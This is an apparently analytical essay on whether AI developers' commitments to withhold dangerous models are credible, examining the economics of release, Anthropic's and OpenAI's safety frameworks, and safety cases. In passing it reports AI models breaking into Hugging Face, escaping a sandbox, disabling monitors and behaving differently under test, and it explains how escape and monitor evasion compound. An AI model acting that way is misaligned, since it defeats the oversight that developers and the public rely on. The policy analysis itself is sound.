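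A developer that promises to withhold dangerous models may mean it. But by the time such a model exists, the company has paid for the training, rented computers to run the model and told investors how fast it expects to grow. These commitments give it a reason to release the model despite its promise.

The sceptic's argument has three premises. First, when the decision comes, the developer gains more from releasing than from refusing. Second, the people who gain from release can change the rule or replace the gatekeeper. Third, outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept its word. If all three hold, a promise to refuse is not credible, meaning that informed outsiders have no reason to expect a refusal when refusing would hurt the developer.

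### What a refusal costs

A hypothetical developer earns $60 billion a year, or about $6.9 billion every six weeks. Its published rules require it to hold a new model for six weeks while engineers repair a safeguard. If 5% of its earnings over those six weeks would go to rivals because of the delay, the developer would earn about $346 million more by releasing the model immediately.

A certain fine of $1 million does not change the choice, because the company can break its rule, pay and still be $345 million ahead. A fine of 3% of annual turnover comes to $1.8 billion. The company then does better to wait if it puts the chance of detection above 346 ÷ 1,800, or about 19%. (The smaller fine matches the maximum for one violation under California's SB 53, and 3% of turnover is the European Union's usual ceiling for makers of general-purpose models.)

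The result depends heavily on the 5%.

| Share of six weeks' revenue lost | Cost of the delay | Chance of detection above which a $1.8 billion fine makes waiting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $346 million | 19% |
| 10% | $692 million | 38% |
| 20% | $1.38 billion | 77% |
| 30% | $2.08 billion | None, because even a certain fine is too small |

Anthropic's accounts suggest that releasing a model late can be expensive. The company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Many of its customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time. But these figures do not show how many would leave during a six-week delay, and older models would still bring in revenue.

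Fines are only one of the things a developer has to weigh. In symbols, it does better to refuse when

*C* < *p* × (*F* + *R*) + *q* × *L* + *H*

Here *C* is the cost of the delay, *p* the chance that outsiders discover the breach, *F* the fine and *R* the damage to the developer's reputation. The extra chance of a disaster if the developer releases now instead of waiting is *q*, and *L* is what the disaster would cost the developer. Finally, *H* is whatever the developer would give up out of concern for other people.

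Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks reputation matters a lot. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible because AI researchers are scarce and employers compete for them. Recruits can reward only conduct they can see, so *R* is inside the bracket with the fine.

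Liability could outweigh everything else in the formula. If the illustrative developer had a market value of $1.5 trillion, as investors expected Anthropic to have, and a disaster would destroy the company, removing a 1-in-4,300 chance of disaster would be worth $346 million to its owners. On these numbers, even a developer that cared only about its shareholders should often wait.

Nobody can measure a chance of 1 in 4,300, and an executive under pressure can easily treat it as zero. The company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so any damage beyond that falls on other people. Insurance might help, since an insurer with billions at stake would want to inspect the safeguards before a launch. But Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole insurance industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors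 include human extinction*).

It is harder to tell whether the developer's own concern about harm favors refusing or launching, let alone how strongly. According to Nolan, Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that has a strong motive to give up revenue. But he may also believe, as Amodei does, that the world is safer with a careful company near the front of the industry. If a less careful rival is about to release a similar model, refusing prevents little harm and loses the careful company some influence, so concern about harm can become a reason to launch.

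The premise therefore does not hold in general. A company this large can easily afford a short delay. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and $346 million is about a quarter of one per cent of that. The sceptic has a stronger case when a refusal lasts many months, while rivals sell something better and the danger stays hard to measure.

### Anthropic as a listed company

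Anthropic went public in mid-November 2026, in the biggest initial offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Its shareholders, including employees, can now judge any delay by its effect on the share price.

Before such a sale, a company must publish a prospectus describing its business and risks. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value. Anthropic also said that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it might misjudge which capabilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledged new models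 might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

Other passages suggest that Anthropic is under pressure to release models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a sceptical close reading by thezvi, concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will not slow frontier development on its own.

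These warnings that Anthropic *may* hold a model back do not oblige it to do so. Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus largely so that investors cannot later claim that the company hid a danger. The warnings do give a gatekeeper some protection, because a shareholder who bought after reading them can hardly claim to have been misled when a launch is delayed.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives the directors firmer protection. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes the company's prospectus, which says they must balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders", the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public purpose. Directors who refuse a release on safety grounds can therefore defend that decision in court even if it loses revenue. But they can also approve a risky release if they weighed the danger. Under Delaware law,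 only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over the balancing, so the people a bad release might harm cannot use this duty to stop it. OpenAI's mission-only rule is stricter on this point.

The new investors also cannot vote out a cautious management. The shares on public sale carry one vote each, but Anthropic's seven co-founders control a special share that always has 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. This pledge leaves them less to gain personally from a launch.

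Anthropic's employees hold their own class of voting shares, and in thezvi's reading the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. As at OpenAI in 2023, a gatekeeper at Anthropic may have more to fear from colleagues who own shares than from outside investors. How a dispute over safety between the Trust's directors and the founders would play out is one of the less clear parts of the arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

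Share prices give little evidence so far. AI shares fell sharply in September after Amodei called on developers to slow down, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on 30 November, the day he announced that the company would delay pretraining a new model (the first and longest phase of training) by at least six weeks. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but it counts against the idea that share prices will fall immediately after every announcement of caution.

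Contracts may put more pressure than the share price on whoever can refuse deployment. Anthropic has committed to pay roughly $500 billion for chips and data centres, some of it over ten years, and it owes the money whether or not it uses them. The Los Angeles Times calls these commitments largely inescapable overhead. Even if no shareholder can remove the directors, the company still has to pay these bills, and its revenue comes mainly from new models.

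### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

A sceptic would also argue that the people who gain from release can rewrite the rule or replace the people who enforce it. After OpenAI's staff and investors reversed Altman's dismissal in 2023, Anthropic's investors asked whether the same could happen there. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic's best-known promise to refuse ended more quietly, when the company revised it.

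Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. If Anthropic's ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Under the May 2025 edition, Anthropic still would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable.

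Anthropic had already included an exception in a footnote to the later edition. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that its models would add little to the existing danger. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, turned the exception into the general policy. Anthropic would now hold back a dangerous model only while it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors, as the news site Semafor reported at the time. The new text separated the measures Anthropic would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic replaced the general pledge with a commitment to publish safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Risk Reports every three to six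 months.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. Anthropic also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments. In 2023 it had hoped its policy would encourage legislation, but little had followed.

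Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, accepted that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He took the change as further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that prompted a warning.

The new condition limits the pledge to a company with a significant lead, so the pledge does not apply in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Amodei wrote in November that US frontier developers "are rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic decides what counts as a significant lead, and if a few months does not, the pledge will seldom apply.

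Anthropic also decides what its calls for restraint cover. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down. In the launch announcement, the company said the slowdown concerned future models able to fully automate AI research, which Dagens PS treats as Anthropic's answer to the apparent contradiction. The distinction is reasonable, since a model that can build its successor poses a different danger. But readers of the essay could not have used that distinction to predict that Opus 5.5 would come out that month.

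Under the policy's terms, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. The people this pledge was supposed to bind could therefore loosen it through their ordinary procedure. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports that Anthropic updated the policy again in August 2026, so they have used that procedure more than once.

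In Anthropic's defence, it made the February change openly. Outsiders would have learned much less if it had kept the pledge and concluded, each time a test result was unclear, that the model had not quite reached the threshold.

Such a rule can be made harder to change. The delay that Kydland and Prescott proposed before rule changes take effect would work for a safety policy. If Anthropic had been required to give a year's notice before weakening the rule, it could not have relaxed it for a model it wanted to launch that spring, and employees, customers and legislators would have had time to object. Requiring the Trust's consent would have made the change harder still. OpenAI's nonprofit must notify California's Attorney General before changing its committee's authority, which is a weaker safeguard of the same kind.

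### Limits that rivals would share

If stopping alone only means falling behind, developers could agree to stop together. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued in an essay for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. In his second essay, published a few hours earlier, Amodei rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but called for governments and companies to govern its pace together.

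A shared limit would reduce the cost of refusing. Consider two developers like the one in the illustrative example. Compared with what happens if both release on schedule, a developer that waits alone loses $346 million to its rival. If both wait, their customers have no newer model to switch to, so suppose each loses only $50 million. Suppose also that each would pay $200 million to avoid the danger, which goes away only if both wait. An agreement to wait would then leave each developer $150 million better off than if both released.

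Each developer would do even better by breaking the agreement. A developer that releases while its rival waits takes the rival's $346 million, which is $196 million more than it gets by waiting. If it suspects that the rival will cheat, it has even less reason to wait. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides want the agreement but neither can trust the other to keep it.

An agreement still makes enforcement easier. The $1.8 billion fine would deter a breach if the chance of detection exceeded about 11% (196 ÷ 1,800), compared with 19% for a developer acting alone. But the main objection to the limit Altman and Brockman propose is that outsiders have no agreed way to measure how capable a model is relative to people, which they would need to detect a breach.

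Several things make such a measure hard to verify. The most capable models may never leave the company. A model's test score depends on how much time, computing power and skill the testers put into getting its best performance, so a developer that wanted a low score could put in less. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which Anthropic calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as Wang and Soni report. The human baseline also changes, because people who work with AI tools can do more each year.

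A limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to check, because data centres are large and chip sales leave records. But it would be cruder, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same number of chips, and whoever ran the agreement would have to keep lowering the limit. In either case, competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may break antitrust law unless a government authorises the agreement.

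### What outsiders can see

The sceptic's last premise is that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer kept its promise. Researchers have tried to check whether companies kept an earlier set of promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments that the White House had drawn up, on subjects such as testing, the security of model weights and public reporting.

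Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each indicator, they looked for a document that each company had published before the end of 2024 showing it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

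OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. Every company had published something about what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues put down to market incentives. On the security of model weights, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none of the others scored above 66.7%.)

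These scores measure public disclosure, not how often companies kept their promises. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. A company can also raise its score by publishing more without changing anything else. An earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* relied on the companies' word too. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. Wang and colleagues report that she found evidence of testing, watermarking and safety research, but less of information sharing and public reporting.

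The White House commitments also did not include a promise to refuse a release. The closest indicator was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, partly because they had built safety assessments into their launch preparations. OpenAI had the highest overall score but did not pass this indicator.

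Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify in advance what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies later report on what they did, for instance after six months. This matters more for a promise to refuse than for most promises, because a company can prove that it tested a model by publishing the results, but if it quietly decides not to hold a model back, outsiders see only an ordinary launch.

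The premise is still too absolute. In the illustrative example, the larger fine works once the chance of detection exceeds 19%, and developers' secrets come out fairly often. The July attack became known through Hugging Face, and employees talked to Axios about unreleased models. Detection is probably much less likely for a decision about internal use that harms nobody outside the company, because few people would know of it and most of them own shares in the company.

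Detection also has to lead to a penalty large enough to change the developer's choice. Google went public in 2004 under the motto "Don't be evil". In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, charged it with deceiving users about their privacy, and a year later brought a second case involving users of Apple's Safari browser. Google settled both without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $22.5 million in the second, then a record, in a year when it took in about $50 billion. A penalty of that size would not change the choice in the worked example, where waiting costs $346 million.

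## What published release criteria can and cannot fix

A developer's promise to refuse deployment is easier to check if it publishes release criteria beforehand, stating the conditions a model must meet before a given deployment. If the criteria are precise enough, an outsider who learns the test results can work out what the gatekeeper should have done. Most published criteria are too loose for that, and two OpenAI launches in 2026 showed where the gaps are.

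### What a criterion has to state

A release criterion must specify six things for anyone to be able to tell whether a company has broken it: the property to measure, the test, the threshold, the required safeguards, who judges the result, and what happens if the model fails. If a company names a test but no threshold, for example, it can run the test, publish the score, and launch the model regardless of the score.

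OpenAI's Preparedness Framework touches on all six, some of them very loosely. The table compares its wording for the public release of a model at the High level in cybersecurity with an invented example, in the right-hand column, that outsiders could check.

| Part | OpenAI's framework | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Risk of "severe harm" from cyberattacks | How often users can get the release version to write a working attack on a previously unknown flaw |
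| Test | Examples only, such as attacks by experts and automated tools | 3,000 attempts by an outside team, using methods the developer has not seen |
| Threshold | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No attempt succeeds |
| Safeguards | Those "meeting High standard", with illustrations | Refusal training, a blocking classifier and identity checks, set as they will be at launch |
| Judge | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides | The outside team reports to the board's safety committee, which certifies the result |
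| Failure | The group may recommend other conditions or better safeguards | No public release until the model passes a new test |

AI Lab Watch's 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI gave no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The invented version supplies one by specifying the number of attempts. If 1 attack in 1,000 worked, the chance that 3,000 independent attempts would all fail would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A clean result is therefore decent evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. After 300 attempts, a clean result would be equally good evidence only that the rate is below 1 in 100.

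The company could still repeat the test until it passed by chance. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, ten tests with no real repair between them would give it a 40% chance of at least one clean result. A serious rule would have to limit retests or pool their results.

Even then, the figures cover only the attacks that the testers thought of. Real attackers do not choose methods at random, and someone who finds one that works will reuse it and tell others. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to its models' abilities, treating any one-time measurement as a lower bound because better tools and techniques may later get more out of the same model.

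A precise threshold can also be one that is met only after the time to act has passed. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, a model is Critical for AI self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained over several months. Anyone with the company's release records could check that. But the threshold is meant to prompt action before such a speedup, and the records would confirm it only after OpenAI had done months of research at five times the 2024 speed. The framework also gives an earlier warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but sets no test for it.

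### Where judgement enters

The other main frameworks depend on similar words. The table includes the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

| Document | Operative words | Who judges | If a rival releases a comparable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Safety Advisory Group, then the chief executive | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on published conditions |
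| Anthropic's policy (May 2025) | Stronger safeguards once a model could "significantly help" people with basic training to make weapons of mass destruction | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic might lower its requirements; since February 2026 it holds back only with a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind's framework (February 2025) | The safety case must be "adequate" | An internal governance body | Google's use of some protections may depend on whether others adopt them |
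| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Proceed only if the risks are "acceptable" | The developer, under criteria it writes and justifies to the EU's AI Office | No express exception |

Google DeepMind is more exact than the rest about one of its cyber levels, which a model reaches if it cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by "an order of magnitude or more". But criminals do not publish their costs, so somebody still has to estimate what such attacks cost with and without the model.

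The EU Code goes furthest in telling developers how to judge a model's risk. They have to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and in most cases let independent evaluators test the model. Developers still decide what risk is acceptable, but they have to defend that decision to a regulator.

OpenAI has reason to let experts use their judgement on a doubtful test result, because no fixed score will work for every model. The problem is that the chief executive appoints the members and chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and may decide without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse his decision, but a criterion this loose gives it little to judge the decision by.

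The clauses about rivals are reasonable in principle, since withholding what is already on sale elsewhere protects few people. OpenAI must judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim to be more protective. An outsider could at least check whether OpenAI announced the change.

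The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, and this second route has no such conditions. A rival's careless launch can therefore make the same safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

The reasoning also fails when several developers use it in turn. Suppose each release raises the overall risk by 5%, which everyone considers too small to matter. After ten releases the risk is 63% higher, even though every developer has followed its rule.

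### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's strictest criterion applies to models at the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general instruction. Under the framework, OpenAI would then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

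OpenAI specified none in April 2025. It had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that the company had not worked out its response.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company called this a preliminary assessment, not a classification. OpenAI had introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger encryption of the weights and more monitoring. It paused the Astra work that did not meet these requirements and let the rest continue.

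On 18 August OpenAI added that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also gave details of one new safeguard, described in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Classifiers check every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI made this mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, although it requires roughly 20% more computing power. The model that broke into Hugging Face had run without monitoring because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it.

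This is much closer to a checkable criterion than "sufficiently minimize". It specifies coverage, a time limit and a price, but no detection rate. The time limit may also measure the wrong thing. In the September escape, the alarm came well within that limit, but the work went on for hours.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". Two days later it began releasing the model, first to selected organisations in its Daybreak programme. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

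OpenAI restricted what most users could do with Astra, keeping its strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. It conceded that this would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It had also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. Based on later tests, the company believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July break-in.

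Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had passed the Critical threshold without first writing the safeguards into the framework. The campaign accused the company of improvising them "at the moment of need" and noted that it had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before the designation. On this view, the halt should have lasted until the new standard existed.

It is hard to show that OpenAI plainly breached the rule. The framework requires the company to specify Critical safeguards, but not in any particular place, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards required for critical capabilities. OpenAI also stopped some training, including work on Astra.

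OpenAI's handling of Astra in August is harder to defend. In May it had written that, out of caution, it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. In early August it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, but it took more than three weeks to classify the model as Critical. If it had followed its earlier practice, the instruction to halt would have applied from the first warning and covered more than the work that fell short of its new security requirements.

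Standards written earlier, in April 2025, probably wouldn't have been better in every respect. Anyone writing them would have been guessing, and OpenAI learned things about monitoring from the July break-in that it had missed. But when a company sets standards for a finished model awaiting release, everyone involved knows which standards would allow it. A company could avoid this by deciding on its safeguards before it sees the final test results.

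OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December 2026, more than three months after it announced the rewrite. The April 2025 edition, which has a gap at the Critical level, was apparently still in force.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An earlier launch had raised the question of who decides what the framework means. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

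The accusation depends on one line in the framework, which requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High level in cybersecurity. These safeguards protect against harm caused by the model itself rather than by a malicious user. The Midas Project argued that the line has no exceptions, and that OpenAI had used the model internally without the required safeguards.

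OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the requirement to apply only to models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction). It judged from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied with the law.

Both sides can cite the framework's text. Its risks column mentions misaligned models "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", while the adjacent safeguards column has no such condition. Another passage calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High or Critical in any category, which favours the accusers. But that passage is in the entry on long-range autonomy, so OpenAI can argue that it applies only to models with that capability.

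The two readings are closer than the dispute suggests, because a lack of autonomy is one way to show that a model is safe from misalignment under the framework. Even on the accusers' reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by documenting its evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone. The readings differ on the burden of proof. On the accusers' reading, OpenAI had to establish that the model lacked autonomy before using it widely, whereas on its own reading it could go ahead unless it found autonomy. The Columbia investigators criticised the same reversal of the burden of proof at NASA.

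In September, Not For Private Gain still listed the accusation among other doubts about OpenAI's compliance. Moving the condition into the safeguards column, or stating that none applied, would have prevented the argument.

### Why the enforceable framework promises less

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presents as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The differences between the two documents matter because a breach of the new one can bring penalties in California.

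| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Response at the top cyber level | Halt development until a safeguard standard exists | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
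| Internal use | Includes major new agents that only staff use | Covered "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight |
| Outside testing | When OpenAI thinks it warranted and can find suitable testers | OpenAI "may" seek it |
| Changes | Reviewed at least once a year | Assessed at least once a year; material changes published within 30 days |

The second row shows the clearest loss. OpenAI copied its definition of a Critical cyber model almost word for word into the new document, as Tier 3, but left out the instruction to halt. The general rule that replaces it is nearly circular, because OpenAI may deploy a model when the risk is acceptable and decides for itself what is acceptable. The new document also omits the clause at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, so nobody could bring the same accusation under it. The timing does not prove that OpenAI dropped the clause because of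 the dispute, since European rules also required a document of this kind.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. That criticism is fair for internal use and the halt, but less so for outside testing, where the older promise already had many conditions. It also overlooks some gains. The new framework covers much smaller disasters, adds large-scale manipulation and loss of control as categories, and requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might change that judgment.

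A critic of regulation could still take the comparison as evidence that enforcement backfires. Suppose a promise brings a company $20 million in goodwill, and the company sees a 10% chance that it will have to break it. Making the promise is worthwhile as long as a breach would cost less than $200 million. If a law raises the cost above that figure, the company will leave the promise out rather than commit to keeping it. SB 53's fines are far too small to have this effect alone, but an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could help others sue it.

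Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two companies showing the same legal caution are a small sample, but they are two of the most important AI developers.

The reply is that the lost promises were worth less than they appear. OpenAI's instruction to halt remains in the document that SB 53 does not enforce. When Astra was designated Critical, the company read that instruction flexibly enough to release the model two days later. A narrower promise that a court can examine may constrain a company more than a broad one that the company interprets alone. Publishing both kinds of promise also shows which ones the company prefers not to be held to.

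The critic's argument works only where the law lets each company write the rule the state will enforce. If the law set a minimum, such as a required response at the highest danger level, a company could not escape it by promising less.

### Safety cases

A threshold can miss a danger that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety case is a structured argument in which the developer has to show that a particular use is safe enough, whatever the source of the danger. Google DeepMind already requires one for some releases.

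Such a case starts from a claim, for example that staff can use a new model for programming without serious risk that it will escape. The developer divides this into smaller claims: that the model rarely tries to escape, that the sandbox would hold if it did, and that monitors would notice an attempt in time. Each claim needs evidence, and the reviewer looks for one that fails or for a danger the argument omits.

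How the claims in a safety case combine matters as much as the claims themselves. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in 1 run in 100, and monitors miss 1 escape in 10. If the two failures are independent, 10,000 runs will produce about 10 unnoticed escapes. If the skill that gets a model out also lets it disable the monitors, the figure could approach 100. A safety case that multiplied the two rates without evidence of independence could therefore understate the number of unnoticed escapes almost tenfold. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that no single failure is disastrous, but agents have already disabled its monitoring.

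OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026, the day the company announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A framework to codify the practice was still in progress.

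By 18 November OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and wrote that its new requirements were slowing releases. At each stage, it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach. This covers internal use and research better than the older thresholds did. But OpenAI still decides what is "sufficient", with no guaranteed review by the board's committee. Safety cases were still an aspiration only seven weeks earlier, and the term alone does not show how demanding the arguments are.

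Other industries have learned that a safety case can become a formality. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, but about 40% of the hazards listed were still open when BAE handed the case over. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. A developer whose earlier models have served millions of users without disaster could easily make the same assumption about the next one.

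A safety case depends on an independent gatekeeper even more than a threshold does. Anyone can compare a score with a pass mark, but finding a hazard missing from a long technical argument takes a reviewer with expertise, time and an incentive to look for flaws. Most of the experts on a new model work for the company that built it.

Developers can combine the two methods, using a threshold to decide when they need a safety case. The essay that Altman and Brockman published with OpenAI researchers on 30 November proposes something like this for the whole industry. Ziua News' *OpenAI propune limite pentru dezvoltarea superinteligenței artificiale* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not lose out to careless ones. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство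 не зможе його контролювати* reports that they would first have to show that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough.

For the thresholds, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it considers the nearest thing to a model's IQ, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing blindly among eight options. When the probabilities vary, the formula is

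perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. The measure is cheap and precise, and an outside evaluator could calculate it on text that the developer has never seen. Comparing companies is harder, because they divide text into tokens differently and would have to agree on a common unit. A larger difficulty is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, including cyberattacks, without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A model could become far more dangerous in that phase of training and never cross a perplexity threshold.

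## What the record of refusals shows

Outsiders can rarely predict a refusal from criteria this loose, but they can also study past refusals. By December 2026 there were enough to compare. Most were disclosed by the companies that refused, so the accounts need careful reading.

### Five questions about a refusal

A refusal is good evidence of a working refusal power only if a company without one would probably have launched. Suppose a flawed model needs another week of work. A company with a strong gatekeeper would wait nine times in ten, and a company with a powerless one would wait eight times in ten, because a week's delay does little harm and both want to avoid a botched launch. An observer who initially thought the two kinds of company equally likely, and then saw the company wait, should put the chance of a strong gatekeeper at 53%. If the repair would take months while a rival gained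 customers, the company with the strong gatekeeper might wait six times in ten and the other only once in ten. Seeing the company wait would then raise the chance to 86%.

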